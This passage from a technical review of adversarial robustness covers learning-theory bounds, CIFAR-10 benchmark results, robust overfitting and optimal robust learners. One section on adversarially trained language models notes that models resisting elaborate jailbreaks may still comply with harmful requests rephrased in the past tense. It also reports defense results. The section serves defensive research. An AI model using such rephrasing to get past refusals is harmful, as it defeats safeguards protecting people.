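where $\beta$ measures the smoothness of $f$. For $\beta = 1$, the change in $f$ is at most proportional to the distance moved. Larger values of $\beta$ mean that $f$ also has smooth derivatives.

The second term is the usual error without an adversary. The first reflects how much $f$ can change within the adversary's reach, and no amount of data removes it. An attack affects the rate only when the first term exceeds the second. For $\beta = 1$, the threshold is $r = n^{-1/(d+2)}$. With a million examples, that is about 0.01 in one dimension and 0.32 in ten. Robustness appears easier to achieve in ten dimensions only because ordinary estimation is already so inaccurate there.

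The theorem assumes that the inputs fill the unit cube, with a density bounded above and away from zero, and that the noise is sub-Gaussian. The estimator that reaches the rate divides the cube into cells and fits a polynomial around the centre of each. The usual neighbourhood size works under small attacks, but under larger ones it should grow in proportion to $r$. A version that does not require $\beta$ or $r$ to be known achieves the same rate up to a logarithmic factor.

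An estimator can have low average error without an attack and still not be robust. Peng and Yang describe an estimator on $[0, 1]$ that is accurate except at about $e^n$ evenly spaced points. These points have probability zero, so they do not affect the average error, but an adversary who can move inputs by only $e^{-n}$ can always reach one. A robust estimate must be accurate throughout the neighbourhood of a typical input, and the local polynomials ensure this.

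### Estimating the lowest adversarial risk

The matching calculation gives the lowest adversarial risk on a sample, and a central limit theorem can describe how much this value varies between samples. Kim and Kwon proved two such theorems for classifiers of any form in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (September 2026).

They first had to change the adversary, because a strict limit of $\varepsilon$ makes the risk discontinuous. Take one positive and one negative example exactly $2\varepsilon$ apart. The lowest adversarial risk is one half, but it drops to zero if they move any farther apart. Kim and Kwon give an example with three classes in which a tiny shift of one point lowers the risk from two thirds to one third.

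Their adversary instead incurs a penalty for moving an example, such as $(\text{distance}/\varepsilon)^p$ with $p > 1$. Moving an example can gain at most one error, and this penalty exceeds one beyond distance $\varepsilon$, so the adversary never moves an example further than that. As $p$ grows, the penalty approaches the strict limit.

Let $\hat R_n$ be the lowest adversarial risk on a sample of $n$ examples, after subtracting the adversary's cost. The first theorem states that

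$$\sqrt n\,\big(\hat R_n - \mathbb E[\hat R_n]\big)$$

approaches a normal distribution. The random variation of $\hat R_n$ is therefore of order $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension. But the theorem centres $\hat R_n$ on its own average, not on the true risk, and the difference between the two can be large. In the 401-feature example, sample after sample would give a value of zero, so a confidence interval based on this variation would be both narrow and wrong.

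The second theorem removes this bias by adding noise with a sufficiently smooth density, such as a Gaussian, to the inputs. It also assumes that the data have light enough tails. The sample value is then centred on the true risk of the noisy data. This risk can differ from the original risk but is never lower, because adding the same noise to both members of a pair leaves their distance unchanged.

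Both theorems require a unique solution to the dual of the matching problem, which determines how much each example contributes to the risk. The six-point example has several solutions, since the classifier can give up on either 6 or 7. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes that have densities with connected supports, as long as the optimal attack does not merge the classes completely.

They also bound the excess risk of the robust classifier learned from $n$ examples. In $d \ge 3$ dimensions, the excess risk is at most of order $n^{-1/d}$ if the data have a finite third moment. The constant is also large. With 20 features and a third moment of one, the bound falls below 100% only after about $10^{58}$ examples. For bounded data of lower intrinsic dimension, that dimension replaces $d$ in the rate. If the estimate of 14 dimensions for MNIST applies here, halving the bound takes about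 16,000 times as much data. For CIFAR-10, with an estimated 35 dimensions, it takes about 34 billion times as much.

### What replaces the Gaussian assumption

The table compares how much more data it takes to halve each error, or the bound on it, in 20 dimensions. The regression rows apply to attacks too small to affect the rate.

| Target | Main condition on the data | Rate | Factor for half the error |
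|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, Dan and colleagues | Gaussian classes | $d/n$ | 2 |
| Linear classifier, Dohmatob | small-ball condition | $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$ | slightly over 4 |
| Regression with $\beta = 20$, Peng and Yang | very smooth function | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 |
| Regression with $\beta = 1$, Peng and Yang | Lipschitz function | $n^{-1/22}$ | 4.2 million |
| Classifier of any form, Kim and Kwon | finite third moment | $n^{-1/20}$ | 1.0 million |

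Dropping the Gaussian assumption slows learning only moderately if the classifier remains linear. If the learner must also choose among classifiers or functions of almost any form, the dimension enters the exponent of the convergence rate, though strong smoothness can offset much of the slowdown. The regression problem has this dependence on dimension even without an adversary. In the classification bound, it comes from the distance between the sample and the true distribution, not from the attack.

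## How the predictions compare with trained neural networks

The theorems so far suggest that robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) should rise with more data, that trained networks should behave like linear models on Gaussian data, and that lower adversarial error in training should mean lower adversarial error on test data. Most of the evidence from trained networks comes from CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ attacks with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a network's score if someone finds a more damaging attack.

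### More images and higher robust accuracy

Schmidt and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 was too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly, because their network fitted the training images under attack but reached only 47% accuracy on test images. If they were right, more images should help. The table gives some RobustBench results. A WideResNet is a convolutional network, and the two numbers after its name are its depth and width.

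| Year | Network | Images added to the original 50,000 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | unlabelled photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
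| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Networks and training methods also changed over these years, so the two rows for 2020 are the fairest comparison. Both come from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) and use the same architecture. In that comparison, the extra photographs added almost nine points.

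In the same paper, going from 200,000 to 500,000 extra photographs raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points, but going to a million gave no further gain. The larger pool contained more images outside the CIFAR-10 classes. This agrees with the Gaussian analysis of self-training by Carmon and colleagues, where a pool with a fraction $\alpha$ of relevant inputs must be $1/\alpha^2$ times as large as a fully relevant one. By that rule, doubling the pool helps only if the relevant fraction stays above 71% of its previous value.

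As of April 2026, the best verified result on RobustBench is still the 73.7% from 2024. The MeanSparse method scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to it lowered this to 73.10%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% under AutoAttack for a transformer that is not on the leaderboard.

### What generated images can add

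Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of generated images by training the same transformer for the same number of epochs and varying only the share of generated images. Accuracy under a 40-step gradient attack was 56.9% with only real images, 71.3% with half real and half generated, and 73.8% with 90% generated. Standard accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%. Some of this gain may come from avoiding repetition, since training on real images alone used each one a thousand times.

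This resembles the Gaussian result, but the images here come from a generator that learned from the CIFAR-10 training set, so RobustBench lists networks trained on them as using no extra data. Generated data of this kind would be useless in the Gaussian model. If a learner fits a Gaussian to its sample and draws new examples from it, their average converges to the average of the original sample, which the learner already had. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to any use of the sample, including this one.

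The 50,000 images, together with the assumptions built into the generator, therefore contained enough information to reach much higher robust accuracy than adversarial training had achieved with those images. The experiments confirm that adversarial training benefits from more images, but contradict the stronger reading of the theorem, that the size of CIFAR-10 itself kept robust accuracy near 47%.

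### Scaling laws and their ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness depends on scale. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, using seven levels of image quality. They then fitted the test loss under attack with

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta},$$

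where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of images, and $E$ and $B$ depend on image quality. For high-quality images, the best use of ten times as much computation was to make the network about 3.0 times larger and the dataset about 3.3 times larger.

The formula implied that earlier networks were too large for the amount of data they saw. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network with 79 million parameters on more data, using the same amount of computation as the previous record holder, which had 267 million. The smaller network was about one point more robust. This is good evidence that data was a limiting factor, and the prediction was made before the network was trained.

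The fitted curve levels off near 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Approaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over $10^{21}$ for the paper's best network. An extrapolation over nearly nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, but a small study of human vision gave a similar ceiling.

Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. Their average accuracy across the whole test set would be 90.5%, assuming they would have labelled all the other images correctly. The researchers judged 727 of the images that fooled the network invalid, because the attack had removed the original object or made it look like another class. Excluding these raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

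Part of the remaining error therefore comes from the constant-in-the-ball definition, which keeps the original label even when what the picture shows has changed. The corresponding bound for a finite sample of CIFAR-10 images had been zero at this attack size, so it did not indicate any limit on robust accuracy.

Data may matter less outside adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models with attacks that do not use the model's gradients, such as random perturbations and geometric masks. Ten times more training data reduced attack success by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. The models also differed in how they were trained, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data.

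### The cost in standard accuracy

Robust networks are still less accurate on unperturbed images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust networks were 7.6 points less accurate on average. For the 41 with an exact architecture match, the difference was 7.9 points.

This resembles the trade-off in the Gaussian model, but the trend over time does not. In the 401-feature example, a classifier can gain robustness only by giving up useful features, whereas on CIFAR-10, standard and robust accuracy rose together from 2018 to 2024. Training on generated images also raised both in Wu and colleagues' experiment. That fits Raghunathan and colleagues' explanation that much of the loss in standard accuracy comes from limited data.

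### A Gaussian result that fails on CIFAR-10

*Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) looked for a case where the simple model's predictions are wrong for real networks. Hayes trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data with attacks far larger than the class means. Attacks this large can make every training example look like it belongs to the opposite class, yet the classifiers usually remained accurate on unperturbed data.

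The reason lies in the gradient steps. With the linear loss, each step changes a weight $w_j$ to

$$w_j + \eta\big(y x_j - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is now the learning rate. The average of $yx_j$ is the feature's mean $\mu_j$, which we take to be positive. When $\varepsilon > \mu_j$, a positive weight falls by $\eta(\varepsilon - \mu_j)$ on average, while a negative one rises by $\eta(\varepsilon + \mu_j)$. The weight keeps crossing zero, but it comes down in small steps and goes back up in large ones, so it spends more time on the positive side, which is the correct one.

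In Hayes's example, $\mu_j = 1$, $\varepsilon = 1.5$ and $\eta = 0.5$. The weight falls by 0.25 at a time and rises by 1.25, so it is positive in five steps out of six. In general, the upward and downward movements must balance over a long run, which means that the weight is positive for a fraction

$$\frac12\left(1 + \frac{\mu_j}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

of the steps. This is always more than half, but for $\varepsilon = 20$ it is only 52.5%.

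With 100 features of mean 1 and unit variance, the classifiers reached perfect standard accuracy for $\varepsilon = 1.5$, 2 and 4. Many weights can have the wrong sign at any moment without affecting the prediction, as long as the others outweigh them. At $\varepsilon = 10$, accuracy averaged between 80% and 90% for the linear and cross-entropy losses, and swung between 0% and 100% for the hinge loss.

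None of these classifiers is robust, because an attack larger than every mean can make the two classes indistinguishable. The exact minimiser of the training objective is a weight of zero, but gradient descent with a fixed step size keeps missing it. The classifier is accurate only because of the direction in which the learned weight differs from zero.

Hayes then trained a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with a ten-step attack. For $\varepsilon = 127/255$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the network's standard accuracy never rose above 10%, the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes. This is probably because attacks of this size can turn nearly every image the same grey, so the network can minimise its loss by giving all classes equal probability.

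This contradicts the idea that a Gaussian linear model can stand in for a network in general. However, the experiment changed the data, the classifier, the number of classes and the learning-rate schedule all at once, so it does not show which change mattered. The smaller of the two failing attacks is also about 16 times the usual size. Schmidt and colleagues' theorem is unaffected because it is about the sample size needed for robustness, not the path of gradient descent.

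### Robust overfitting

Ordinary training can usually continue until a network fits its data perfectly without making it less accurate on test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that continued adversarial training can increase robust test error. On CIFAR-10, this error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% with further training, even though the robust training loss kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets.

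| Dataset | Lowest robust test error, $\ell_\infty$ | At the end of training, $\ell_\infty$ | Lowest robust test error, $\ell_2$ | At the end of training, $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 63.0% | 94.8% |

The lowest errors slightly understate the true error, because the researchers picked them using the test set. Even so, stopping early made plain adversarial training as robust as TRADES, which had a reported error of 43.4%. TRADES also overfitted, and its error rose from 44.1% to 50.6% in a repeat of the experiment. Training for too long may therefore account for about 8 of the 50 percentage points in the 2018 gap on CIFAR-10.

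Smoother learning-rate schedules and larger networks did not prevent the problem. Penalties on the weights and two common ways of altering the training images did no better than early stopping. The only method that sometimes did better than early stopping was training with additional unlabelled data.

These results contradict the prediction that lower adversarial training error means lower adversarial test error, but they are consistent with uniform convergence, which only limits the difference between the two errors. If that difference can be as large as 50 points, the test error can rise by 8 points while the training error falls.

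### Theories of robust overfitting

The Gaussian linear model can produce the same pattern. In the earlier example with $n = d$ and $\ell_2$ attacks of size 0.5, gradient descent from zero first moves along the average of $y_i x_i$. After long training it approaches the largest-margin classifier, so adversarial accuracy falls from 58% to 51%. But standard accuracy also falls, and it would fall in ordinary training too. The model therefore does not explain why networks overfit so much more in adversarial training.

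Other theories cover models that fit their training data exactly. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) argues that an exact fit can reduce robustness even when the labels are clean. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) considers estimators that pass through every noisy observation. Some of these estimators have the best possible error rate when there is no attack.

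Peng and Yang give an example of an estimator whose errors are isolated in narrow spikes at the training inputs, where it jumps to the noisy observation. An attack can move an input onto one of these spikes. More data puts the training inputs closer together, so a smaller attack is enough to reach one.

This only resembles robust overfitting, because adversarial training fits the region around each example and so removes such spikes. Fitting the training data under attack is not always harmful. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can reach almost zero adversarial training loss and still have a small adversarial test error, provided that the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the attack is small enough. Chen, Cao and Gu had proved a similar result for linear classifiers.

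Algorithmic stability addresses the length of training more directly. A training method is stable if replacing one example barely changes the trained model, and stable methods have a small gap between training and test error. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for robustness to random perturbations, describes an analysis by Xiao and co-authors in which the adversarial loss adds a term to the stability bound.

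The extra term arises because the gradient of the adversarial loss can jump. For a linear classifier, the gradient contains $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$, which changes by $2\varepsilon$ when a weight crosses zero, the same jump that kept Hayes's weights oscillating. Two almost identical models can therefore receive quite different updates, and the differences can add up over many steps. That would explain why longer training hurts, but the result is an upper bound, so it does not prove that the jumps cause the overfitting.

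### The law of robustness

Under the law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke proved for a broad family of distributions, a model needs at least on the order of $nd$ parameters to fit $n$ noisy examples of dimension $d$ smoothly. A model with fewer parameters can still fit the examples, but its output must change sharply between some nearby inputs. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, $nd$ is 154 million if $d$ is the number of pixel values, but only 1.75 million if $d$ is the estimated intrinsic dimension of 35. This range is too wide for the robust networks above to provide a test of the law.

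A later version by Wu and co-authors applies to every bounded distribution. Under this version, the Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast the output can change, must be at least of order $n^{1/d}$. For CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004 with $d = 3{,}072$ and 1.36 with $d = 35$, so the result hardly constrains a network.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robust generalization. More and colleagues connect the two for the squared loss. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the label noise, $\hat R$ the training error without an attack, and $\rho$ the attack radius. Since an attack changes the output by at most $L\rho$, the adversarial training error is at most $(\sqrt{\hat R} + L\rho)^2$. The expected error can never be below $\sigma^2$, so the gap between adversarial training and test error is at least

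$$\sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{\hat R} + L\rho\big)^2 .$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, $\hat R = 0.04$ and $L\rho = 0.1$, the gap is at least $0.25 - 0.09 = 0.16$. A smooth model that fits the noise must therefore generalize poorly under attack.

More and colleagues combine this inequality with Rademacher bounds to find how large $L$ must be. Over all Lipschitz functions, $L$ must again be of order $n^{1/d}$, whatever the attack radius. For functions with small expected loss, the bound depends on the radius and is informative only when $n^{-1/d}$ is small. For CIFAR-10, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.996.

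The theory resembles robust overfitting in that both involve a model that fits its training data too closely. But the theory requires noisy labels, and More and colleagues report no experiments. Rice and colleagues' finding that larger networks still overfit does not contradict the law, because having enough parameters is only a necessary condition in it.

### Adversarially trained language models

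For language models, adversarial training aims to make a model refuse harmful requests however a user phrases them. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that existing methods keep the adversarial risk low on their training prompts but not on the full range of prompts people could write. A model may resist an elaborate attack yet comply when a user rephrases the same request in the past tense.

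To cover more of that range, the researchers used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position. Given a harmful response, the model generated 1,000 prompts that might lead to it. They kept the 16 most effective prompts for each type of harmful request, 1,600 in total, and then trained on worst-case perturbations of the vectors that represent the words in these prompts.

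The models were tested on 100 harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful if any of five attack methods worked. For Llama3-8B, the success rate was 36%, compared with 88% for the same kind of adversarial training on ordinary prompts and 77% for the best earlier defense. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was 18%, compared with 93% and 75%.

Raising the number of prompts per request from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of the strongest attack on Llama3-8B from 54% to 22%. The quality of the prompts mattered even more than their number, since a single effective prompt per request gave better protection than the 16 least effective ones. Quality also mattered for the photographs added to CIFAR-10, where adding more images stopped helping once they became less relevant.

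Hu and colleagues cite the sample-size theorem of Schmidt and colleagues as one reason for the gap. Their experiment is consistent with the theorem's general conclusion but does not test the theorem, because the training attack had a limited number of steps but no fixed radius, which leaves no value for $\varepsilon$. The strongest test attack generated its prompts with the same technique used for the training data, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it would be against an unfamiliar attack.

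They also prove that the adversarial risk on generated prompts is close to the true risk if the generated prompts are distributed similarly to real ones. This holds for any distribution, but they assume the similarity and do not measure it. They also keep only the most effective prompts, which changes the distribution, so the theorem does not cover their training set.

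## August and September 2026: robust learning at no extra distribution-free cost

In 2019 the best general guarantee for robust learning allowed for a sample size exponential in the VC dimension $v$ of the class, while ordinary learning needs a sample proportional to $v$. In August 2026, Montasser closed this gap for problems in which some classifier in the class is perfectly robust. For every distribution and every choice of perturbation sets, the new learner has an adversarial risk of at most $\eta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once

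$$n \ge C\,\frac{v + \log(1/\delta)}{\eta}$$

for a universal constant $C$. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved the same result independently in September by a different method, and also covered problems in which no classifier is perfectly robust. If $R^*$ is the lowest adversarial risk in the class, the risk of their learner is at most

$$R^* + C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(v+\log(1/\delta))}{n}} + \frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

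Achieving an excess risk of $\eta$ therefore takes at most order $(v+\log(1/\delta))/\eta^2$ examples, and fewer when $R^*$ is small. If $R^*$ and $\eta$ are both 1%, the sample size is of order $100(v+\log(1/\delta))$ instead of $10{,}000(v+\log(1/\delta))$. Montasser's paper has a weaker bound for this case, with an extra factor of $\log^2 n$ under the square root.

These rates cannot be improved in general, because the theorems cover the case where the adversary changes nothing. That case is ordinary learning, which has matching lower bounds.

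The theorems also tighten several earlier guarantees for special cases. When the adversary has only $k$ perturbations of each input, the bound loses its factor of $\log k$, which was about 8,700 for images the size of CIFAR-10. Learning with tolerance previously required a sample that grew with the dimension of the input space, and the theorems' rate now holds without tolerance. The gain is small for half-spaces, because RERM already needed only order $d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

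AI models contributed to both papers. Montasser used ChatGPT and Codex to help develop several of the ideas and proofs. Hanneke and Shaeiri write that their main technical ideas came out of a long iterative process with ChatGPT and Claude Fable 5.

### Voting over random subsamples

Both learners use bagging, short for bootstrap aggregation, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. They run RERM on many random subsamples of the data and take a majority vote of the resulting classifiers.

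The version that Hanneke and Shaeiri call binomial bagging keeps each training example independently with probability 1/2, so every subset of the $n$ examples is equally likely. The idealised learner runs RERM on all $2^n$ subsets and combines the resulting classifiers by vote. Montasser's version picks a random number $t$ between $n/4$ and $n-1$ and draws $t$ examples, with replacement, from the first $t$ in the sample. Such a draw contains about 63% of those $t$ examples, some of them more than once.

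Voting was already known to help without an adversary. *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (Larsen, 2023) recounts that every proper learner needs an extra factor of $\log(1/\eta)$ for some classes, and that whether an improper learner could avoid it was an open problem for more than thirty years. Hanneke solved the problem in 2016 with a vote over about $n^{0.79}$ overlapping subsamples. Larsen then proved that plain bagging also achieves the optimal rate, with a number of subsamples that grows only logarithmically in $n$. Voting thus saves a logarithmic factor in ordinary learning, but under attack it can make learning possible where it otherwise would not be, because every proper learner fails on the 2019 counterexample.

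### The counting proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof for the perfectly robust case takes about two pages and starts from a leave-one-out test. The test removes one of the $n$ training examples, trains the vote on the others, and attacks the removed example. This is repeated for every example, and $q$ is the number of successful attacks. They show that $q$ is at most $60v$ whenever some classifier in the class fits the sample perfectly under attack.

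For each of the $q$ failures, we fix one perturbation $z_i$ of the removed example at which the vote is wrong, and call it the witness for example $i$. Suppose $v = 1$ and there were 60 failures.

1. Half of all subsets of the sample omit example $i$. Those are exactly the subsets that vote when example $i$ is removed. Since the vote is wrong at $z_i$, at least half of their classifiers are wrong there. At least a quarter of all subsets therefore give a classifier that errs at $z_i$.
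2. Averaged over all subsets, a classifier errs at 15 or more of the 60 witnesses. No classifier can err at more than 60, so at least one subset in 16 must give a classifier that errs at 12 or more.
3. A class of limited VC dimension can produce only a limited number of patterns of right and wrong answers on a fixed set of points. By Sauer's lemma, the limit for $v = 1$ and 60 points is 61 patterns. At least one pattern with 12 or more errors must therefore come from at least $1/(16\times 61)$, or one in 976, of all subsets.
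4. A classifier trained on example $i$ is right at every allowed perturbation of it, including $z_i$. Every subset that produces this pattern must therefore omit the same 12 or more examples, and at most one subset in $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ does so.

The last two steps contradict each other, so 60 failures are impossible when $v = 1$. For general $v$ and $q \ge v$, the same steps give

$$2^{q/5} \le 16\left(\frac{eq}{v}\right)^v,$$

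which is false whenever $q \ge 60v$. When $v$ is large, it is already false at $33v$.

Because the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, a removed example can be treated as a fresh test example. The expected adversarial risk of the vote trained on $n-1$ examples is therefore at most $60v/n$. For a guarantee that holds with high probability, the learner trains a vote on the first $t$ examples for many values of $t$ and takes a majority of those votes.

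This argument holds for perturbation sets of any size and shape. It requires only one witness per failure and a training method that fits every perturbation of the examples it is given.

### Why the vote succeeds where one classifier fails

The 2019 counterexample shows how much difference the vote makes. In its version with 300 inputs, a random 200 occur and each classifier has 100 flaws. When RERM trains on 100 examples, on average about 55 of the resulting classifier's flaws are near inputs that occur but are missing from the sample, so its adversarial risk is about 27%.

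The vote is wrong at a flaw only if at least half of the runs return the one classifier that has it. A classifier trained on a random half of the sample typically has 13 or 14 flaws near inputs in the other half. Training on another subset can return the same classifier only if that subset also omits all of those inputs. With 13 such inputs, the classifier can get at most one vote in 8,192, far fewer than the half needed for an error.

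Montasser's proof expresses the same difference through the order of two operations. Let $f_S$ be the classifier that RERM returns on a random sample $S$. An adversary facing a single classifier picks the perturbation after seeing it, so the average damage at $(x,y)$ is

$$\mathbb E_S\Big[\sup_{z\in U(x)}\mathbf 1\{f_S(z)\ne y\}\Big].$$

Against a vote over many samples, the adversary needs one perturbation that fools at least half of the classifiers at once. The relevant quantity is then

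$$\sup_{z\in U(x)}\Pr_S\big[f_S(z)\ne y\big].$$

The perturbation that maximises this probability depends on the input but not on any particular sample, so the adversary loses nothing by fixing in advance where to move each input. For a fixed choice of destinations, robust learning is ordinary learning on the moved inputs. Moving the inputs cannot raise the VC dimension, so the standard theory applies and shows that the share of examples for which the maximum reaches one half is at most of order $v/n$. The argument fails for a single classifier because the adversary's choice then changes with the sample.

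Some classes do allow a proper learner to imitate the vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the projection number of a class, the smallest $k \ge 2$ for which the following holds: given any finite collection of classifiers from the class, some member of the class agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a fraction $1/k$ of them dissent. If $k$ is finite, replacing the vote with such a member gives a proper robust learner that needs order

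$$\frac{k\,v\log k + \log(1/\delta)}{\eta}$$

examples. In the counterexample, the majority is the constant $+1$, and every member of the class disagrees with it somewhere, even at points where almost no other classifier dissents.

### Problems with no perfectly robust classifier

When every classifier in the class makes some adversarial errors, a simple majority vote is too crude. The vote is wrong wherever half of the classifiers are wrong, so its error rate can be twice the average share of wrong classifiers. Doubling matters little when that average is close to zero, but if the best classifier has a risk of 10%, it could leave the learner with a risk of 20% no matter how much data it had.

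Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore keep the share of classifiers that answer $+1$ as a score. They average this score over votes trained on the first $t$ examples, for each $t$ from about a third to two thirds of the sample. The learner answers $+1$ when the average is above a threshold, which they choose to give the fewest adversarial errors on the last third of the sample.

The proof compares the examples that a subsample keeps with those it omits. Let $r$ be the smallest number of adversarial errors that any classifier in the class makes on the sample. On the kept examples, the classifier trained on the subsample does at least as well as the classifier with $r$ errors, so it makes at most $r/2$ errors on average. It can make more errors on the omitted examples. The difference between the two counts at the witness points is a sum with random signs, $+1$ for an omitted example and $-1$ for a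 kept one, so Rademacher complexity bounds the average excess by a term of order $\sqrt{vn}$.

The witnesses are fixed before the random signs are drawn, so this is the ordinary Rademacher complexity of the class. The dimension factors in the bounds of Yin and colleagues and of Awasthi and colleagues came from taking the worst perturbation separately for each classifier, which this proof avoids. A refinement that ignores small losses gives the sharper rate for small $R^*$.

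### The number of RERM runs

Running RERM on $2^n$ subsets is infeasible, but a random sample of them is enough. Montasser's learner needs order $v^* + \log(1/\delta)$ runs, where $v^*$ is the dual VC dimension, compared with order $n^v$ for the 2019 learner. The dual VC dimension appears because the selected classifiers must reproduce the full vote at every point of the input space simultaneously. The runs can be done in parallel, whereas the boosting in the 2019 learner must proceed one round at a time.

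Montasser proved that the dependence on $v^*$ is unavoidable for learners that access the class only through the classifiers RERM returns. For every $v$, there are classes with $v^* = 2^{v+1}-1$ on which any such learner that runs RERM fewer than $v^*$ times can have adversarial risk above one fifth with probability at least one third, however many examples it has. Such a learner therefore needs at least 2,047 runs for $v = 10$ and about 2.1 million for $v = 20$. Montasser notes that without an adversary, three runs and a majority vote achieve the optimal rate for every class.

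The case $v = 1$ shows how the construction works. Here $v^* = 3$, so two runs should not be enough. The class contains very many classifiers, one of them perfectly robust, and the sample leaves so many candidates that the two runs will almost certainly return other classifiers, $f_1$ and $f_2$. The input space contains a point $A$ where every classifier except $f_1$ outputs $+1$, and a point $B$ where every classifier except $f_2$ outputs $-1$. The adversary can move positive examples to $A$ and negative ones to $B$.

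| | Answer at $A$ | Answer at $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| $f_2$ | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| Every other classifier, including the robust one | $+1$ | $-1$ |

Each of the two returned classifiers gives the same answer at $A$ and $B$, so the learner cannot distinguish the points, and any prediction it makes there is wrong half the time on average. A third returned classifier would give different answers at $A$ and $B$. No other pair of points in this class can get the same answer from each of three returned classifiers and still need opposite labels.

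### The Gaussian gap and the worst case

Hanneke and Shaeiri call their result particularly striking in light of the extra cost that Schmidt and colleagues proved in the Gaussian model. Putting numbers on the two results shows how far apart the settings are. In the earlier Gaussian example with $d = 10{,}000$, ordinary learning reached a risk of about 1% with one example, and robust learning with six. The classifiers there were half-spaces through the origin, a class with VC dimension 10,000. For the general bound $60v/n$ to fall to 1%, the sample has to contain

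$$\frac{60 \times 10{,}000}{0.01} = 60 \text{ million}$$

examples, with or without an adversary.

Loose constants explain only part of the difference between six and 60 million, because on some distributions learning a half-space does take a huge sample. One such distribution has 10,000 inputs, each a very long vector along a different coordinate axis, with labels chosen by tossing coins. A half-space through the origin can fit any such labels. One input has a probability of 94.6%, and the other 9,999 share the remaining 5.4% equally. A learner sees only the labels of the inputs in its sample, so on average it is wrong on half of the unseen inputs. Reaching an expected risk of 1% takes about 184,000 examples. If the vectors are long enough, an attack with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ makes no difference, so robust learning needs the same number.

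In the Gaussian model, by contrast, every example gives information about the same mean vector, which helps with all future inputs, so both kinds of learning need very few examples. The model is only nearly realizable, so the bound $60v/n$ does not strictly apply to it, and the comparison between six and 60 million is only one of scale.

When a perfectly robust classifier exists, the new theorems cap the sample size needed for robust learning at order $v/\eta$, even where ordinary learning is trivial. They don't determine how much more data robust learning needs than ordinary learning on a particular distribution. In the column construction of 2022, for example, the classifiers agree on every input that occurs, so ordinary learning needs no data, while robust learning needs samples from most of the columns. Estimating the extra data needed for a given dataset still requires a theory or an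 experiment about that kind of data.

### Limits of the guarantees

The bounds are useful only when the sample is much larger than the VC dimension. For half-spaces on the CIFAR-10 training images, $v$ is 3,073 and $n$ is 50,000, so the bound $60v/n$ is 3.7. The sharper constant of 33 lowers it to 2.0. Both values are too large to guarantee anything. For neural networks with millions of parameters, the VC dimension is typically far larger.

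Both learners' guarantees are only relative to the best classifier in the class. In the 401-feature Gaussian example, that classifier has an adversarial risk of 21.2%, and bagging cannot achieve a lower risk.

The learner also has to know the perturbation set of each training example exactly. This is easy for an $\ell_\infty$ ball, but nobody has a usable description of the set of all alterations that leave a photograph recognisable to a person. The assumption of independent draws remains, although *Robust Online Learning* (2026) studies a setting in which the clean inputs need not come from a distribution.

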